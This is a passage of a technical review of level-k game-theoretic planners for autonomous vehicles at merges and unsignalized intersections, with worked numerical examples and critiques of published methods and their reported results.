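Tian and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with random starting positions and driver types. In 93.4% of them, both cars reached their lanes without colliding, leaving the road, crossing into oncoming lanes or getting stuck. Seven people then drove the other car with a keyboard, ten times each, without knowing how the planner worked. Of these 70 trials, 62 (88.6%) succeeded. The researchers note that people may have driven more aggressively than usual because nobody could get hurt. Eight failures are too few to establish that people were harder to deal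 with than the simulated drivers. The study did not include a car that drove without estimating the other driver's depth, so it is unclear how much the estimate helped.

Sankar and Han compared different uses of the estimate in a highway lane change. Their planner adds a safety margin around each human-driven car, with one part for errors in the simplified vehicle model and another for errors about the driver. It multiplies the second part by the probability that the driver is at level 0, the assertive level in their model. At first it assumes everyone is at level 0, so the margins start at full size and shrink only around drivers who act cautiously. The planner then picks the plan with the best worst-case result within these margins.

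| Safety margin | Collision rate | Lane-change rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 78% |
| Adjusted to the belief | 2% | 93% |
| Always full | 1% | 75% |

The adjusted margin prevented nearly as many collisions as the full one and let the car change lanes much more often. However, all the human drivers in this scenario were at level 1, so shrinking the margin was always right. The results do not show how often the car would crash after mistaking an assertive driver for a cautious one.

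### Acting to find out

The planners described so far learn from whatever the other driver does. *Anytime Game-Theoretic Planning with Active Reasoning About Humans' Latent States* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a planner that also considers how much its own actions will reveal about the other driver. It estimates two hidden traits, the driver's level and a rationality coefficient λ, which multiplies the rewards in the quantal response formula. A driver with a high λ almost always picks the best action, while a driver with λ near 0 picks almost at random. Because it estimates both traits, the planner can distinguish between a driver who reasons at a different level and one who makes more mistakes.

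*Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions* (2023), by Dai, Bae and Isele of the Honda Research Institute, tested this idea in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. The car has to move into a lane of dense traffic before it reaches a stopped vehicle. It can shift half a metre towards the new lane, which signals its intention and gives the other driver a chance to respond. The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, with a bonus for actions that reduce its uncertainty about the other drivers.

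The researchers first checked the estimates against single simulated drivers whose level they knew. With the bonus, the planner gave the correct level a probability above one half in 85 to 87.5% of runs, compared with about 81% without it and 50% for random guessing between the two levels.

They then tested lane changes among cars that followed a standard car-following rule instead of level-k reasoning. The comparison included an existing planner that predicts the other cars' paths with a neural network but does not treat the encounter as a game. The table shows the results of 50 runs per planner with six other cars. A timeout means the car got too close to the stopped vehicle without merging, or stood still for more than 15 seconds.

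| Planner | Average time to merge | Collisions | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-k with bonus | 10.2 s | 8% | 6% |
| Level-k without bonus | 12.6 s | 12% | 10% |
| Neural-network prediction | 31.5 s | 4% | 16% |

The level-k planner merged three times as fast as the neural-network planner, and was useful even among drivers who did not fit its model. It also had more collisions, though only four against two. Dai and colleagues suggest adding a limit on the probability of a collision, like the one Li and colleagues used.

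### Estimating style as well as depth

A model with two or three levels can represent only two or three kinds of driver. Sankar and Han avoid this limit by treating the probability assigned to a level as a degree of aggressiveness. But a probability of 50% could then describe either a moderate driver or one the car has observed too briefly to judge.

*An Interaction-aware Evaluation Method for Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021) separates these by adding a second trait, social value orientation, a measure from social psychology of how selfish a person is. It varies continuously, so two drivers at the same level can differ in how much they care about delaying someone else.

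The left-turn model from the previous section also estimates a style. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A social-aware game-theoretic decision-making model for autonomous vehicle considering interaction styles*, use recorded driving to define a parameter for how drivers interact. The car estimates this parameter for the other drivers as it approaches and includes it in a level-k game. In simulations, the model estimated drivers' styles accurately and was safer than the comparison methods. Level-k reasoning still determines how drivers respond to one another, but the model can attribute differences between them to style as well as depth.

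Other recent work differs on whether to keep the levels. *CHARMS* (2025) keeps them as driver types and cites human overconfidence to justify the assumption each driver makes that everyone else is one level lower. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) instead estimates the driver's intention, such as yielding or merging aggressively. An intention is closer to what the car needs to know, but the designer must specify in advance how drivers with each intention move, for example from recorded demonstrations, whereas in a level-k model the movements follow from the rewards and the level-0 rule.

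The estimate can also work with a planner that chooses from a continuous range of control inputs instead of a short list of actions. Eganov (2025) uses such a planner in *A Cognitive Hierarchical Framework for Multivehicle Collision-Free Traffic Management of Unregulated Intersections*, a master's thesis at Auburn University. Eganov simulated two cars reaching a crossroad at the same time, with and without a level estimator that allows one of them to change its depth during the encounter. The method produced collision-free trajectories, but the simulations did not test the harder case in which both drivers adapt.

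### When the other driver adapts too

The main objection to this approach is that a driver's level may change before the planner can estimate it. *A Survey on Autonomous Vehicle Control in the Era of Mixed-Autonomy* (2020) notes that the Michigan planners assume the human plays at a fixed level, while the autonomous car keeps revising its estimate and its actions. Köprülü and Yıldız reply that human drivers also adapt to one another's styles.

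Suppose car B in the numerical example has braked twice, sees A hesitate, and decides to go after all. A's belief that B is at level 1 is 0.964 at that point. When B accelerates, the belief falls only to 0.84, which is still above the threshold of 0.79. Without the 99% safety limit, A would go at the same time as B. A would wait only after a second acceleration, which would lower the belief to 0.52. The belief changes slowly because the calculation assumes that B has had the same level all along, so the earlier braking counts as much as the latest action.

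The roundabout planner avoids this delay because it relies on the latest action. In one trial, the human driver first accelerated, then realised that the cars were too close and slowed down. The planner reclassified the driver from assertive to cautious, and the autonomous car went first.

But if both cars used this planner from identical positions, they could brake and accelerate together in a loop, like two cars that only extrapolate each other's motion. Estimating the other driver's depth does not break the loop by itself, though a small difference in position or timing could.

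#### Letting the level change

The 2021 planner of Tian and colleagues handles drivers who change their minds by including in the belief update a probability that the driver's hidden traits change between steps. Suppose B has a 10% chance of switching levels at each step. Before B accelerates, A's belief in level 1 falls from 0.964 to 0.871, because B might have switched. After the acceleration it falls to 0.58, so A waits one step earlier than it would if it assumed B's level was fixed. However, A can never be more than 90% sure of B's level at the next step. If safety depended on B being at level 1, A could not meet a 99% safety requirement however long it watched. Dai and colleagues, who built on this planner, went back to assuming that the traits stay fixed during an encounter.

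Köprülü and Yıldız go further and let a driver choose a level from moment to moment. For their "dynamic level-k" model, they first train separate driving policies for levels 1, 2 and 3, then train another policy that picks one of these levels every half second based on the distances and speeds of nearby cars. The model does not maintain a belief about any other driver's level. This makes it practical in crowded traffic, where a car would otherwise have to track many drivers, but it also means the model keeps no record of how a particular driver behaved.

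They tested the model on a simulated highway merge based on a stretch of Interstate 80 in California, with 4 to 28 cars and 1,050 runs for each combination. The table shows how often the tested car crashed. A dash marks a combination with no reported result.

| Other cars | Level-1 car | Level-2 car | Level-3 car | Dynamic car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 1.5% | – | – | – |
| Level 1 | 20.7% | 2.3% | – | – |
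| Level 2 | – | 6.9% | 2.8% | – |
| Level 3 | – | – | 4.7% | – |
| Mix of levels 0 to 3 | 37.1% | 3.9% | 6.1% | 1.5% |
| Dynamic | – | – | – | 1.2% |

Each fixed-level car did well among cars one level below it, the traffic it was trained for, and worse among cars of its own level. In mixed traffic, the dynamic car crashed less than half as often as the best fixed-level car. The very large gap between the dynamic car and the level-1 car is less informative, because the level-1 car had apparently not learned to follow other cars safely outside its training conditions. About 90% of its crashes in mixed traffic were into the car ahead.

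The dynamic car also had an advantage in training, because it practised in mixed traffic and the fixed-level cars did not. A fairer comparison would include a car that trained in the same mixed traffic but chose its acceleration without going through the levels. Without that comparison, we cannot tell whether the improvement comes from switching levels or from more varied practice. When every car was free to change level, which is the case most relevant to the objection, the crash rate was only 1.2% (last result in the table). So mutual adaptation need not lead to the loop described above, at least in a merge where the cars' positions usually differ.

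#### Modelling the other driver's learning

*Pride and Prejudice* (June 2026) instead builds the human's side of the learning into the game. It models an encounter as Bayesian persuasion, in which one party chooses what to reveal, knowing that the other will update its beliefs. A level-2 driver chooses a move by anticipating how a level-1 driver will interpret it and respond. Even drivers who do not want to communicate reveal their preferences through their speed, acceleration and position.

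This planner can predict that creeping forward will change what the other driver expects, as well as what that driver does. But the recursion has to end at some level, and here the level-1 driver interprets the move with a level-0 model of the car, as if the car were not trying to influence anyone. A person who suspects that the car is creeping forward only to make them brake, and therefore doesn't brake, is reasoning one step beyond the model.

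## Depth as right of way, chosen by trying every allocation

The planners in the previous section have to infer a driver's depth, but connected autonomous vehicles (CAVs), which exchange data with each other or with the roadside, can choose their own. Fang and colleagues let a CAV take any depth, and use the depths as rights of way at a busy unsignalized intersection, to decide which vehicle passes a point of conflict first.

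The planner gives one depth to each traffic stream, which consists of the vehicles that share an approach and a movement, such as going straight from the north. A depth allocation is one complete assignment of depths to all the streams. Every 0.1 seconds, the planner repeats these steps:

1. List the possible depth allocations.
2. Under each allocation, plan a trajectory for every vehicle with a lattice planner.
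3. Calculate each vehicle's mean distance to its destination along its planned trajectory.
4. Score the allocation by adding up the inverses of these distances.
5. Adopt the allocation with the highest score, and move each CAV one step along its trajectory.

A vehicle that travels steadily from 40 m to 10 m from its destination has a mean distance of 25 m. If it had to wait on the way, its mean distance would be larger and it would add less to the score, so the score reflects the delays each allocation would cause. Fang and colleagues tried several measures of efficiency and kept this one because it performed best.

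The CAVs are meant to cooperate without a central coordinator, which could become a bottleneck, and without a negotiation protocol, which human drivers would not follow. They can do this if each one runs the same calculation on the same data and so reaches the same allocation. The allocation does not bind human drivers, who choose their actions in a separate game in the simulations. If a human goes out of turn, the planner can respond only at its next update.

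### Two meanings of depth

In level-k reasoning with the usual level-0 rule, a level-1 vehicle waits at an intersection and a level-2 vehicle goes. Fang and colleagues give each stream its own depth to prevent collisions and deadlocks. This works only if a vehicle instead gives way to every vehicle with a lower depth. The table compares the two meanings of depth for three cars whose paths all cross.

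| Depth | Strict level-k reasoning | Depth as right of way |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | goes | passes first |
| 1 | waits, expecting the others to go | passes second |
| 2 | goes, expecting the others to wait | passes third |

Under the strict meaning, the cars at levels 0 and 2 collide even though all three cars have different depths.

The two meanings differ in which plans a vehicle responds to. If vehicle i has depth k_i, its plan is:

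- in strict level-k reasoning, the best response to the level-(k_i − 1) plans of all the other vehicles, whatever their real depths are
- with depth as right of way, the best response to the actual plans of the vehicles whose depth is lower than k_i

Fang and colleagues' definition could mean that a vehicle plans around only the level directly below its own, or around all lower levels. They define level 1 as planning around the trajectories of level 0, and the higher levels "by that analogy". But if level 2 planned only around level 1, it could collide with a level-0 vehicle, so the right of way works only if each vehicle plans around all lower levels.

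The second meaning also avoids circular reasoning, because the planner starts with the lowest depth and each later plan depends only on plans it has already fixed. It prevents mistakes about other vehicles' depths as long as those vehicles are CAVs, because a CAV at depth 2 has the identities and plans of the CAVs ahead of it in the order. But depth loses its psychological meaning, since a depth of 2 only places a vehicle later in the order and doesn't imply that it reasons about what others think. The method is therefore closely related to planners that rank vehicles by priority.

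Fang and colleagues credit this use of k to a 2020 conference paper by Huisheng Wang, Yuejiang Li and H. Vicky Zhao. In a related paper, *Research on Intelligent Traffic Control Methods at Intersections Based on Game Theory*, Wang, Zhao and Li (2020) describe a similar model in which lower-level vehicles decide first and a high-priority emergency vehicle is given level 0. However, k also sets how far ahead a vehicle looks in their model. A level-0 vehicle maximizes its immediate reward, while a level-k vehicle considers its reward k steps ahead, so the emergency vehicle goes first but looks less far ahead than the others.

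Their simulations suggest that this matters. When all vehicles had the same level and traffic was undisturbed, 200 cars took 21% less time to get through at level 1 than at level 0. Fang and colleagues avoid the problem by using the same trajectory planner for vehicles at every depth.

Another solution is to represent priority separately from reasoning level. For intersections without signals, *Uncontrolled intersections decision-making method for intelligent driving vehicles based on Level-K* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2025) first classifies the vehicles' reasoning levels from their predicted trajectories, then adds a sequential priority to the game. A planner could then give an assertive driver a late place in the crossing order without changing the reasoning level it assigns to that driver.

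### Counting the allocations

The preprint writes the set of allocations as A with the subscript "lane" and the superscript 2. This looks like a common notation for ordered pairs drawn from a set, here the set of traffic streams. One stream gets level 0, another gets level 1, and the rest get level 2, so n streams have n(n − 1) possible allocations.

The preprint's description leads to the same number. Fang and colleagues first give each stream a different depth, then lower every depth above 2 to 2. Two full orders that agree on the first two streams therefore become the same allocation. With eight streams, each allocation corresponds to 720 orders of the remaining six.

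| Streams | Allocations, n(n − 1) | Full orders, n! | Pairs of streams that share level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | 12 | 24 | 1 of 6 |
| 6 | 30 | 720 | 6 of 15 |
| 8 | 56 | 40,320 | 15 of 28 |

The simulated intersection has four approaches with one or two streams each. With the maximum of eight streams and three vehicles in each, the planner would need 56 × 24 = 1,344 trajectories every 0.1 seconds, compared with nearly a million if it tried every full order of the streams.

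Grouping vehicles into streams keeps the list of allocations short. Ordering 24 vehicles individually would give 552 allocations even with the cap at level 2, and about 6 × 10²³ full orders. Planners that rank individual vehicles therefore need a different kind of search. *Energy- and Time-Efficient Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Planning Using Augmented DAG Search* (2026) plans for 10 to 40 vehicles, and its results depend on the order in which it adds them. It picks a starting order by rule and can then swap pairs of vehicles as long as a swap improves the result. Li and colleagues instead reduce the number of participants by checking when each vehicle's part in the game starts and ends.

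#### Only conflicts need an order

The number of full orders overstates the size of the problem, because two streams need an order only if their paths conflict. To count the distinct sets of priorities, *Simultaneous Computation with Multiple Prioritizations in Multi-Agent Motion Planning* (2025) draws a point for each vehicle and a line between any two that affect each other. Each line then becomes an arrow from the vehicle that goes first to the one that gives way. Each way of choosing the arrows' directions without creating a loop is a distinct set of priorities. In a loop, for example, A would wait for B, B for C and C for A.

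When one stream goes straight from each of the four directions, opposite streams do not conflict but every other pair does. Either stream can have priority in each of these four conflicts, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. In two of them, the priorities form a loop around the intersection. That leaves 14 distinct sets of priorities, compared with 24 ways to rank all four streams.

The capped method tries 12 allocations at this intersection, so it saves very little computation, and most of the 12 do not set an order for every conflict. Four do, because they give levels 0 and 1 to opposite streams. If north and south have those levels, east and west share level 2 but do not conflict. Opposite streams then move together, as they would at a traffic light. In the other eight allocations, the streams at levels 0 and 1 cross each other, and so do the two at level 2. If north has level 0 and east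 has level 1, for example, the levels do not determine whether south or west goes first.

The saving is larger at a more complex intersection. Fang and colleagues count nearly ten conflicts in theirs, and ten conflicting pairs would allow at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of priorities. That is many more than 56 but far fewer than 40,320.

#### Streams that share level 2

When two conflicting streams are both at level 2, each plans around the streams at levels 0 and 1, but nothing makes either give way to the other. The lattice planner can avoid only the trajectories it already has, and vehicles at the same level have no set planning order. Two vehicles could therefore both aim for the gap behind the level-1 stream.

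Frequent replanning solves part of this problem. Once the first stream has cleared the intersection, the planner can move the waiting streams up to levels 0 and 1, so it doesn't need to decide in advance which stream will go fifth and which sixth. But if two level-2 streams are already close to their shared conflict point, the planner may give one a higher right of way too late for the other to stop.

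Prioritized planners face the same choice between speed and safety. According to *Limiting Computation Levels in Prioritized Trajectory Planning with Safety Guarantees* (Xu, Scheffe and Alrifaee, 2024), planning in parallel takes about the same time however many vehicles there are, but makes it hard to guarantee that they will not collide. Planning in sequence can provide that guarantee, but takes longer with each vehicle that has to wait for another's plan. The paper's method lets some vehicles plan in parallel and keeps this safe with reachability analysis, which works out where a vehicle could get to within a given time. In simulations, it needed about 64% fewer sequential steps than fully sequential planning, with no loss in solution quality.

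Wang and colleagues have a simpler rule for vehicles with the same level, which decide in the order they entered the intersection. Either solution would work in the method of Fang and colleagues, who don't specify a rule for streams that share level 2.

### Why the cap does not suit a right of way

Fang and colleagues limit depth to 2 because they want to prevent CAVs from behaving unreasonably and because people normally reason no more than two steps deep. For the human limit, they cite driving research, such as that of Tian and colleagues, that took it from laboratory games. *An Interaction-aware Evaluation Method for Highly Automated Vehicles* also stops at level 2, based on an economics experiment. But Albaba and Yildiz mention experiments in which people reasoned up to level 3, and they suggest that the maximum may depend on the game.

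These experiments support a cap on depth if depth has its strict meaning, in which each level adds another layer of beliefs about other drivers. If few people reason three levels deep, a planner gains little by preparing for them, and a CAV that reasoned this way might confuse everyone else.

They don't show how many vehicles a driver can wait for. The last of five drivers to arrive at a crossing only needs to let the other four go, which takes patience and a good view of the road but no nested beliefs about what anyone else is thinking. Likewise, a CAV at depth 4 would plan around four sets of known trajectories. To a human driver, its behaviour would look like that of any other car waiting its turn.

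The cap could still be useful for other reasons. It limits computation, and there is little point in fixing the end of a long order that the planner will revise a tenth of a second later. Human drivers might also refuse to wait through a long sequence of CAVs, which would make a detailed order unreliable. But these reasons don't explain why the cap is 2, since a limit based on them would depend on computing power, the number of conflicts and the share of human drivers. The cap also weakens the protection that Fang and colleagues wanted from giving each stream its own depth, since any streams from the third onwards have to share.

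### A worked case

With three streams, the cap makes no difference because the streams can take levels 0, 1 and 2, so a three-stream example shows the effect of the score alone. In an illustrative case, stream A has three cars going straight, stream B has one car going straight, and stream C has one car turning across the others. All three streams conflict with each other. A car's mean distance to its destination is 20 m if its stream goes first, 25 m if second and 40 m if third.

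The score for a set of planned trajectories is the sum of 1/d over all vehicles, where d is a vehicle's mean distance. A car adds 1/20 = 0.05 in first place, 1/25 = 0.04 in second and 1/40 = 0.025 in third. The table shows what each stream contributes under each of the six allocations.

| Order (level 0, 1, 2) | A, three cars | B, one car | C, one turning car | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.150 | 0.040 | 0.025 | **0.215** |
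| A, C, B | 0.150 | 0.025 | 0.040 | **0.215** |
| B, A, C | 0.120 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.195 |
| C, A, B | 0.120 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.195 |
| B, C, A | 0.075 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.165 |
| C, B, A | 0.075 | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.165 |

Stream A goes first because it has the most cars, as Fang and colleagues intended. They criticise a rival method for serving batches of cars in order of arrival, which lets a lone car that arrives first hold up several longer streams.

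Taking the inverse of the distance also favours cars that are about to leave. Reducing a car's mean distance from 25 m to 20 m adds 0.01 to the score, but reducing it from 40 m to 35 m adds less than 0.004. A car with a mean distance of 1 m contributes as much as 20 cars at 20 m. This helps clear the intersection, but a small change for one departing car can outweigh the effect on a whole stream of cars still approaching.

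The first two allocations have the same score, because B and C have one car each and the score does not yet distinguish turning from going straight. This tie is a problem when each vehicle does its own calculation. If the car in B adopts the order A, B, C while the car in C adopts A, C, B, both expect to go second and may collide. If each adopts the other's order, both expect to go third and wait. This brings back the symmetry of the two-car game, which the allocation was supposed to break.

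Near-ties between allocations are risky too. Small differences in sensor data could lead two CAVs to choose different allocations, and a small movement by one car could reverse the order at the next update. The algorithm has no term that favours keeping the previous allocation. A shared tie-breaking rule would resolve exact ties, and requiring a new allocation to beat the old one by some margin would prevent most reversals.

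### The correction for turning vehicles

At real intersections, turning vehicles usually have to give way to vehicles going straight. To include this norm, Fang and colleagues studied encounters between the two at an intersection in Shanghai. They fitted a logistic model, which estimates the probability p that the straight-going vehicle passes first:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 0.0925 d_turn − 0.1332 d_straight + 2.35

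Here d_turn and d_straight are the two vehicles' initial distances to their destinations in metres. If both distances are 20 m, the straight-going vehicle passes first with a probability of 82%. At 40 m each, the probability is 67%, and at about 58 m each the advantage disappears. Setting p to one half gives the distances at which neither vehicle has the advantage:

d_turn = 1.44 d_straight − 25.4

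By this formula, a turning car 32.2 m from its destination has the same claim to go first as a straight-going car 40 m from its own. The turning car has to be nearer to make up for its lower priority.

The score combines the distances of turning and straight-going cars, so the planner should convert each turning car's distance into the straight-going distance with the same claim to right of way. Solving the formula for d_straight gives (d_turn + 25.4) / 1.44. A turning car at 20 m then counts like a straight-going car at 31.5 m, and contributes 0.032 to the score instead of 0.05.

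In the preprint's final objective, each turning vehicle instead contributes 1 / (1.44d − 25.4), where d is labelled as the straight-going distance. If d is the straight-going distance equivalent to the turning vehicle's position, the denominator equals d_turn, so the vehicle contributes 1 / d_turn and the correction has no effect. If d is the turning vehicle's own distance, the correction works in the wrong direction.

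The next table shows each alternative applied to the worked case. The middle columns give the turning car's contribution in first, second and third place.

| Treatment of the turning car | First (20 m) | Second (25 m) | Third (40 m) | Best order | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, 1/d | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.025 | A, B, C or A, C, B | 0.215 |
| Printed expression, own distance | 0.294 | 0.094 | 0.031 | C, A, B | 0.439 |
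| Inverse conversion, 1.44/(d + 25.4) | 0.032 | 0.029 | 0.022 | A, B, C | 0.212 |

Using the single turning car's own distance in the printed expression puts that car ahead of all four cars going straight. The expression gives a turning car more weight than a straight-going car at the same distance if that distance is between 17.6 m and 57.7 m. Below 17.6 m, the expression is negative for a turning car. A turning car with a mean distance of 18 m adds 1.92 to the score, while one at 17 m subtracts 1.09. The planner could therefore raise its score by holding a turning car back to keep its mean distance just above 17.6 m, even if the car could have left the intersection.

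The inverse conversion breaks the tie as intended, putting the turning car last. With this conversion, C would need ten turning cars to go ahead of the three cars in A, compared with four without a correction.

The preprint's pseudocode suggests that Fang and colleagues meant the inverse conversion, since it converts each vehicle's distance to a straight-going distance before adding it to the total. But it then mistakenly adds up the distances instead of their inverses and picks the allocation with the largest total. Uncorrected, this would put the three cars in A last in the worked case, because the distances then total 165 m, compared with 125 m for the order A, B, C.

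These are probably write-up mistakes in the 2023 preprint's formulas. The simulation code or the journal article that Fang and colleagues published in May 2024 may use the intended conversion. Anyone who builds the planner from the preprint should use (d + 25.4) / 1.44 and check that turning cars give way.

Even the intended conversion has limits. The model describes which of two vehicles tends to go first, given how far away both are at the start, but the planner uses it to weigh the mean distances of whole streams against each other. A formula that correctly predicts the order of two cars may not be a good guide to how many turning cars it is worth delaying to let one straight-going car through.

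### Whether every vehicle gains

Fang and colleagues call the search for the best allocation a cooperative game, in which players form coalitions and pursue a common goal. The review *Game Theoretic Application to Intersection Management* (2023) classes level-k reasoning as non-cooperative because each player chooses its own strategy, so Fang and colleagues' method is a hybrid of the two.

They list three conditions that a cooperative game should meet:

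- **Superadditivity:** two vehicles earn at least as much together as they would in total apart, or R(V₁) + R(V₂) ≤ R(V₁ ∪ V₂), where R is the reward of a vehicle or coalition.
- **Individual rationality:** each vehicle earns more in the coalition than it would alone.
- **Group rationality:** the goal of the whole system is the sum of the individual rewards.

The method satisfies group rationality by design, because the score is a sum over vehicles. Superadditivity is also easy to satisfy, since vehicles that plan together can always repeat what they would have done apart, if the list of allocations includes it.

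Individual rationality is harder, and the algorithm never checks it. Suppose in the worked case the car in B arrived first, followed by A and then C. If the streams went in order of arrival, the score would be 0.195 and B would contribute 0.05. The planner instead chooses the order A, B, C, which raises the score to 0.215 but lowers B's contribution to 0.04, so B would have been better off without the coalition. If the alternative had been a deadlock, B would have gained along with everyone else. Whether the condition holds therefore depends on what would have happened without cooperation.

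The loss could also grow over time. The score gives no extra weight to a car that has already waited a long time. If new cars keep joining stream A, that stream can keep going first, and the car in B may have to wait for a gap. Serving vehicles in order of arrival is less efficient but guarantees everyone a turn.

When CAVs have a single owner, as in a taxi fleet, a loss for one vehicle may not matter as long as the fleet gains. Private owners have less reason to accept such a loss. The vehicles that gain could compensate those that lose, which game theorists call transferable utility, but the method has no such payments. The score could also include waiting time, or the method could reject any allocation that delays a vehicle beyond a set limit.

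Several of the same researchers later took up this problem. In *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that existing methods are difficult to use among human drivers because they overlook the individual needs of the cooperating vehicles. They replace the search over depths with an adaptive potential game, which they also tested in the field. In a potential game, a single function tracks what each player gains or loses by changing its own action. A set of actions that maximizes this function is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no vehicle can do better by changing only its own action.

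## Setting levels or roles by rule

Trying every allocation, as Fang and colleagues do, takes a lot of computation, and vehicles can reach different results. A fixed rule avoids the search. Each vehicle sets every vehicle's level or role from the scene, for example from who is nearer to the intersection, and then plans once. Drivers already settle many encounters by such rules, for example by giving way to the car on the right. The planner doesn't have to infer what the other driver is like, and an engineer can check in advance which levels or roles the rule will assign in any scene. But the planner never compares the result with the alternatives, so it may send one car ahead of a long queue when the opposite order would save time.

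### A level for each vehicle from its surroundings

Lin and colleagues use a rule of this kind in the tree-search planner they presented at AAMAS 2026, a conference on multi-agent systems. Every vehicle starts with a level-0 plan, a cautious baseline rather than a type of driver. To find this plan, the planner assumes that the other vehicles will keep their current speed and searches for a trajectory that stays well clear of them. According to Lin's 2026 PhD thesis at the University of Glasgow, *Safety-Critical Decision Making and Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles in Mixed Traffic*, the level-0 plan weights safety 50 times as heavily as speed and adds a 0.6 m buffer around each vehicle.

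The planner then assigns each vehicle level 1 or level 2, depending on how complicated its situation is. The thesis defines a score

C = w₁/d + w₂m + w₃c,

where d is the vehicle's distance from the centre of the intersection, m is the number of vehicles nearby, and c is the number of predicted conflicts with other vehicles' trajectories. A vehicle has level 2 if its score exceeds a threshold, and level 1 otherwise.

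For example, suppose the weights are 20, 0.5 and 1, and the threshold is 5. A car 10 m from the centre with four vehicles nearby and three conflicts scores 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so it has level 2. A car 20 m away with two vehicles nearby and one conflict scores 3, so it has level 1.

Each vehicle plans only around lower-level vehicles whose paths conflict with its own. Two paths conflict if the vehicles would reach the same area at nearly the same time. Lin estimates that when there are eight vehicles, checking for conflicts reduces the number each one must consider from seven to three or four.

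Taken literally, this definition gives a level-1 vehicle no other vehicles to plan around, because no vehicle on the road has level 0. In the thesis, Lin solves this by having a level-1 vehicle assume that all the others will follow their level-0 baselines, and a level-2 vehicle treat other level-2 vehicles as level-1 vehicles.

Monte Carlo tree search then finds the response. At each step, a vehicle can choose from 15 combinations of acceleration and turning. The search looks nine steps (1.8 seconds) ahead and discards any action that would lead to a predicted collision or take the vehicle off the road. This removes about 70% of the actions and leaves four or five to explore.

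### Who goes first under this rule

Lin and colleagues argue that the cautious baseline makes the whole hierarchy safe, because each level inherits the safety margins of the level below and adds to them. In the thesis, these margins are 0.6 m for level 0, about 0.72 m for level 1 and about 0.84 m for level 2.

But the best response to a cautious driver is often to go, so two level-1 cars would both go, as in the earlier worked example with a cautious level 0. Discarding unsafe actions gives only partial protection, because the planner checks for collisions using the other car's predicted positions, and these predictions are wrong when each car expects the other to wait. Replanning every 0.2 seconds gives the cars a chance to correct the mistake. Lin accepts that any guarantee above level 0 depends on accurate predictions.

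The same reasoning suggests that a level-2 vehicle will tend to give way to a level-1 vehicle. The rule assigns level 2 to vehicles that are close to the centre and have many conflicts, so it can favour a car that is further away, the reverse of what most drivers would expect.

The rule also can't decide which vehicle goes first when their situations are identical. Lin and colleagues tested the planner with four vehicles, each 18 m from the centre and turning left. All four have the same distance, neighbours and conflicts, so they have the same score and level. In the thesis, Lin shifts each starting position by up to 5 cm. With the illustrative weights above, this changes a score by about 0.003, which would rarely move a vehicle across the threshold. Lin attributes the break in symmetry to randomness in the tree search and small differences in position, both of which would be present without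 levels.

### Tests with four and eight vehicles

In the second test, eight vehicles approached from four directions at once. Those in the inner lanes turned left and those in the outer lanes went straight. Lin and colleagues compared their planner with a plain tree search, a planner that looks for a Nash equilibrium, and a Stackelberg planner, in which one vehicle leads and the others respond.

| Test | Planner | Collisions | Arrivals | Travel time | Computation per step |
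|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four vehicles | Level-k tree search | 0% | – | 5.3 s | 21 ms |
| | Plain tree search | 10.7% | – | 8.5 s | 60 ms |
| | Nash | 14.1% | – | 9.1 s | 75 ms |
| | Stackelberg | 18.2% | – | 9.7 s | 54 ms |
| Eight vehicles | Level-k tree search | 0% | 95.3% | 9.8 s | 61 ms |
| | Plain tree search | 21.6% | 65.1% | 13.2 s | 117 ms |
| | Nash | 35.2% | 53.1% | 13.8 s | 89 ms |
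| | Stackelberg | 47.8% | 34.7% | 14.3 s | 72 ms |

The level-k planner did best on nearly every measure, but about one in 20 vehicles in the eight-vehicle test failed to clear the intersection in time. Vehicles also came within 3 m of each other in 3.6% of the recorded closest approaches, compared with 15.9% for the plain search.

Confidence in the zero collision rates depends on the number of trials. Lin and colleagues mention ten in their statistical analysis of the four-vehicle test. If the true collision rate were p, the probability of no collisions in ten trials would be (1 − p)¹⁰, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 26%. However, the table may include more runs, because 10.7% is not a possible share of ten trials. Lin reports 40 trials of each test in the thesis, again with no collisions, which lowers that 26% limit to about 7%.

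The plain search had three collisions in 40 trials with four vehicles and nine in 40 trials with eight. If the two planners were equally safe, the plain search would have all the collisions by chance about 12% of the time with four vehicles. With eight, the chance is about 0.1%, so the other planner's advantage there is very unlikely to be luck.

It is less clear that the levels produced it. The thesis also reports the four-vehicle results (no collisions, 5.3 s and 21 ms) for a tree search that Lin describes before introducing levels. Lin attributes the lack of collisions there to the removal of unsafe actions. The eight-vehicle test is better evidence for the levels, because it includes a plain search that Lin describes as the earlier planner without level-k reasoning. But the level-k planner also ignores vehicles whose paths don't conflict, and separating the two effects would require a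 test with this filter and no levels.

#### Computation and visibility

The level-k planner took less computation time because it ran fewer simulations, up to 300 per step compared with up to 1,000 for the others. Assuming each planner ran its maximum number, a single level-k simulation took slightly longer than a plain search simulation when there were four vehicles, and about 1.7 times as long when there were eight. Getting better results from fewer simulations is still an advantage.

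Lin and colleagues say in one place that their method reduces complexity by 21 orders of magnitude, and in another by 81. Their own figures imply about 80, because eight vehicles with 15 actions over nine steps have 15⁷² (about 10⁸⁵) possible joint plans, and their search takes about 10⁵ operations. But this compares all possible plans with those a search samples, and a plain tree search also samples only a tiny fraction of them. Counted in the same way, the plain search would take about 1.1 million operations, roughly eleven times as many as theirs.

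The planner also assumes that every vehicle can see everything. On a real road, a parked van could hide one car from another, so the two would count different numbers of neighbours and conflicts. Even a small measurement error could matter near the threshold. Two vehicles might then assign different levels to a third, which a fixed rule should prevent.

### Adding human drivers

In the thesis, Lin extends the planner to traffic with human drivers but does not assign them levels. An autonomous car predicts a human driver's motion with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that calculates a driver's acceleration from their speed and the gap to the car ahead. The car estimates how aggressive the driver is from their recent acceleration and keeps a larger distance when its prediction is less certain. At every level, it plans around all human drivers whose paths conflict with its own.

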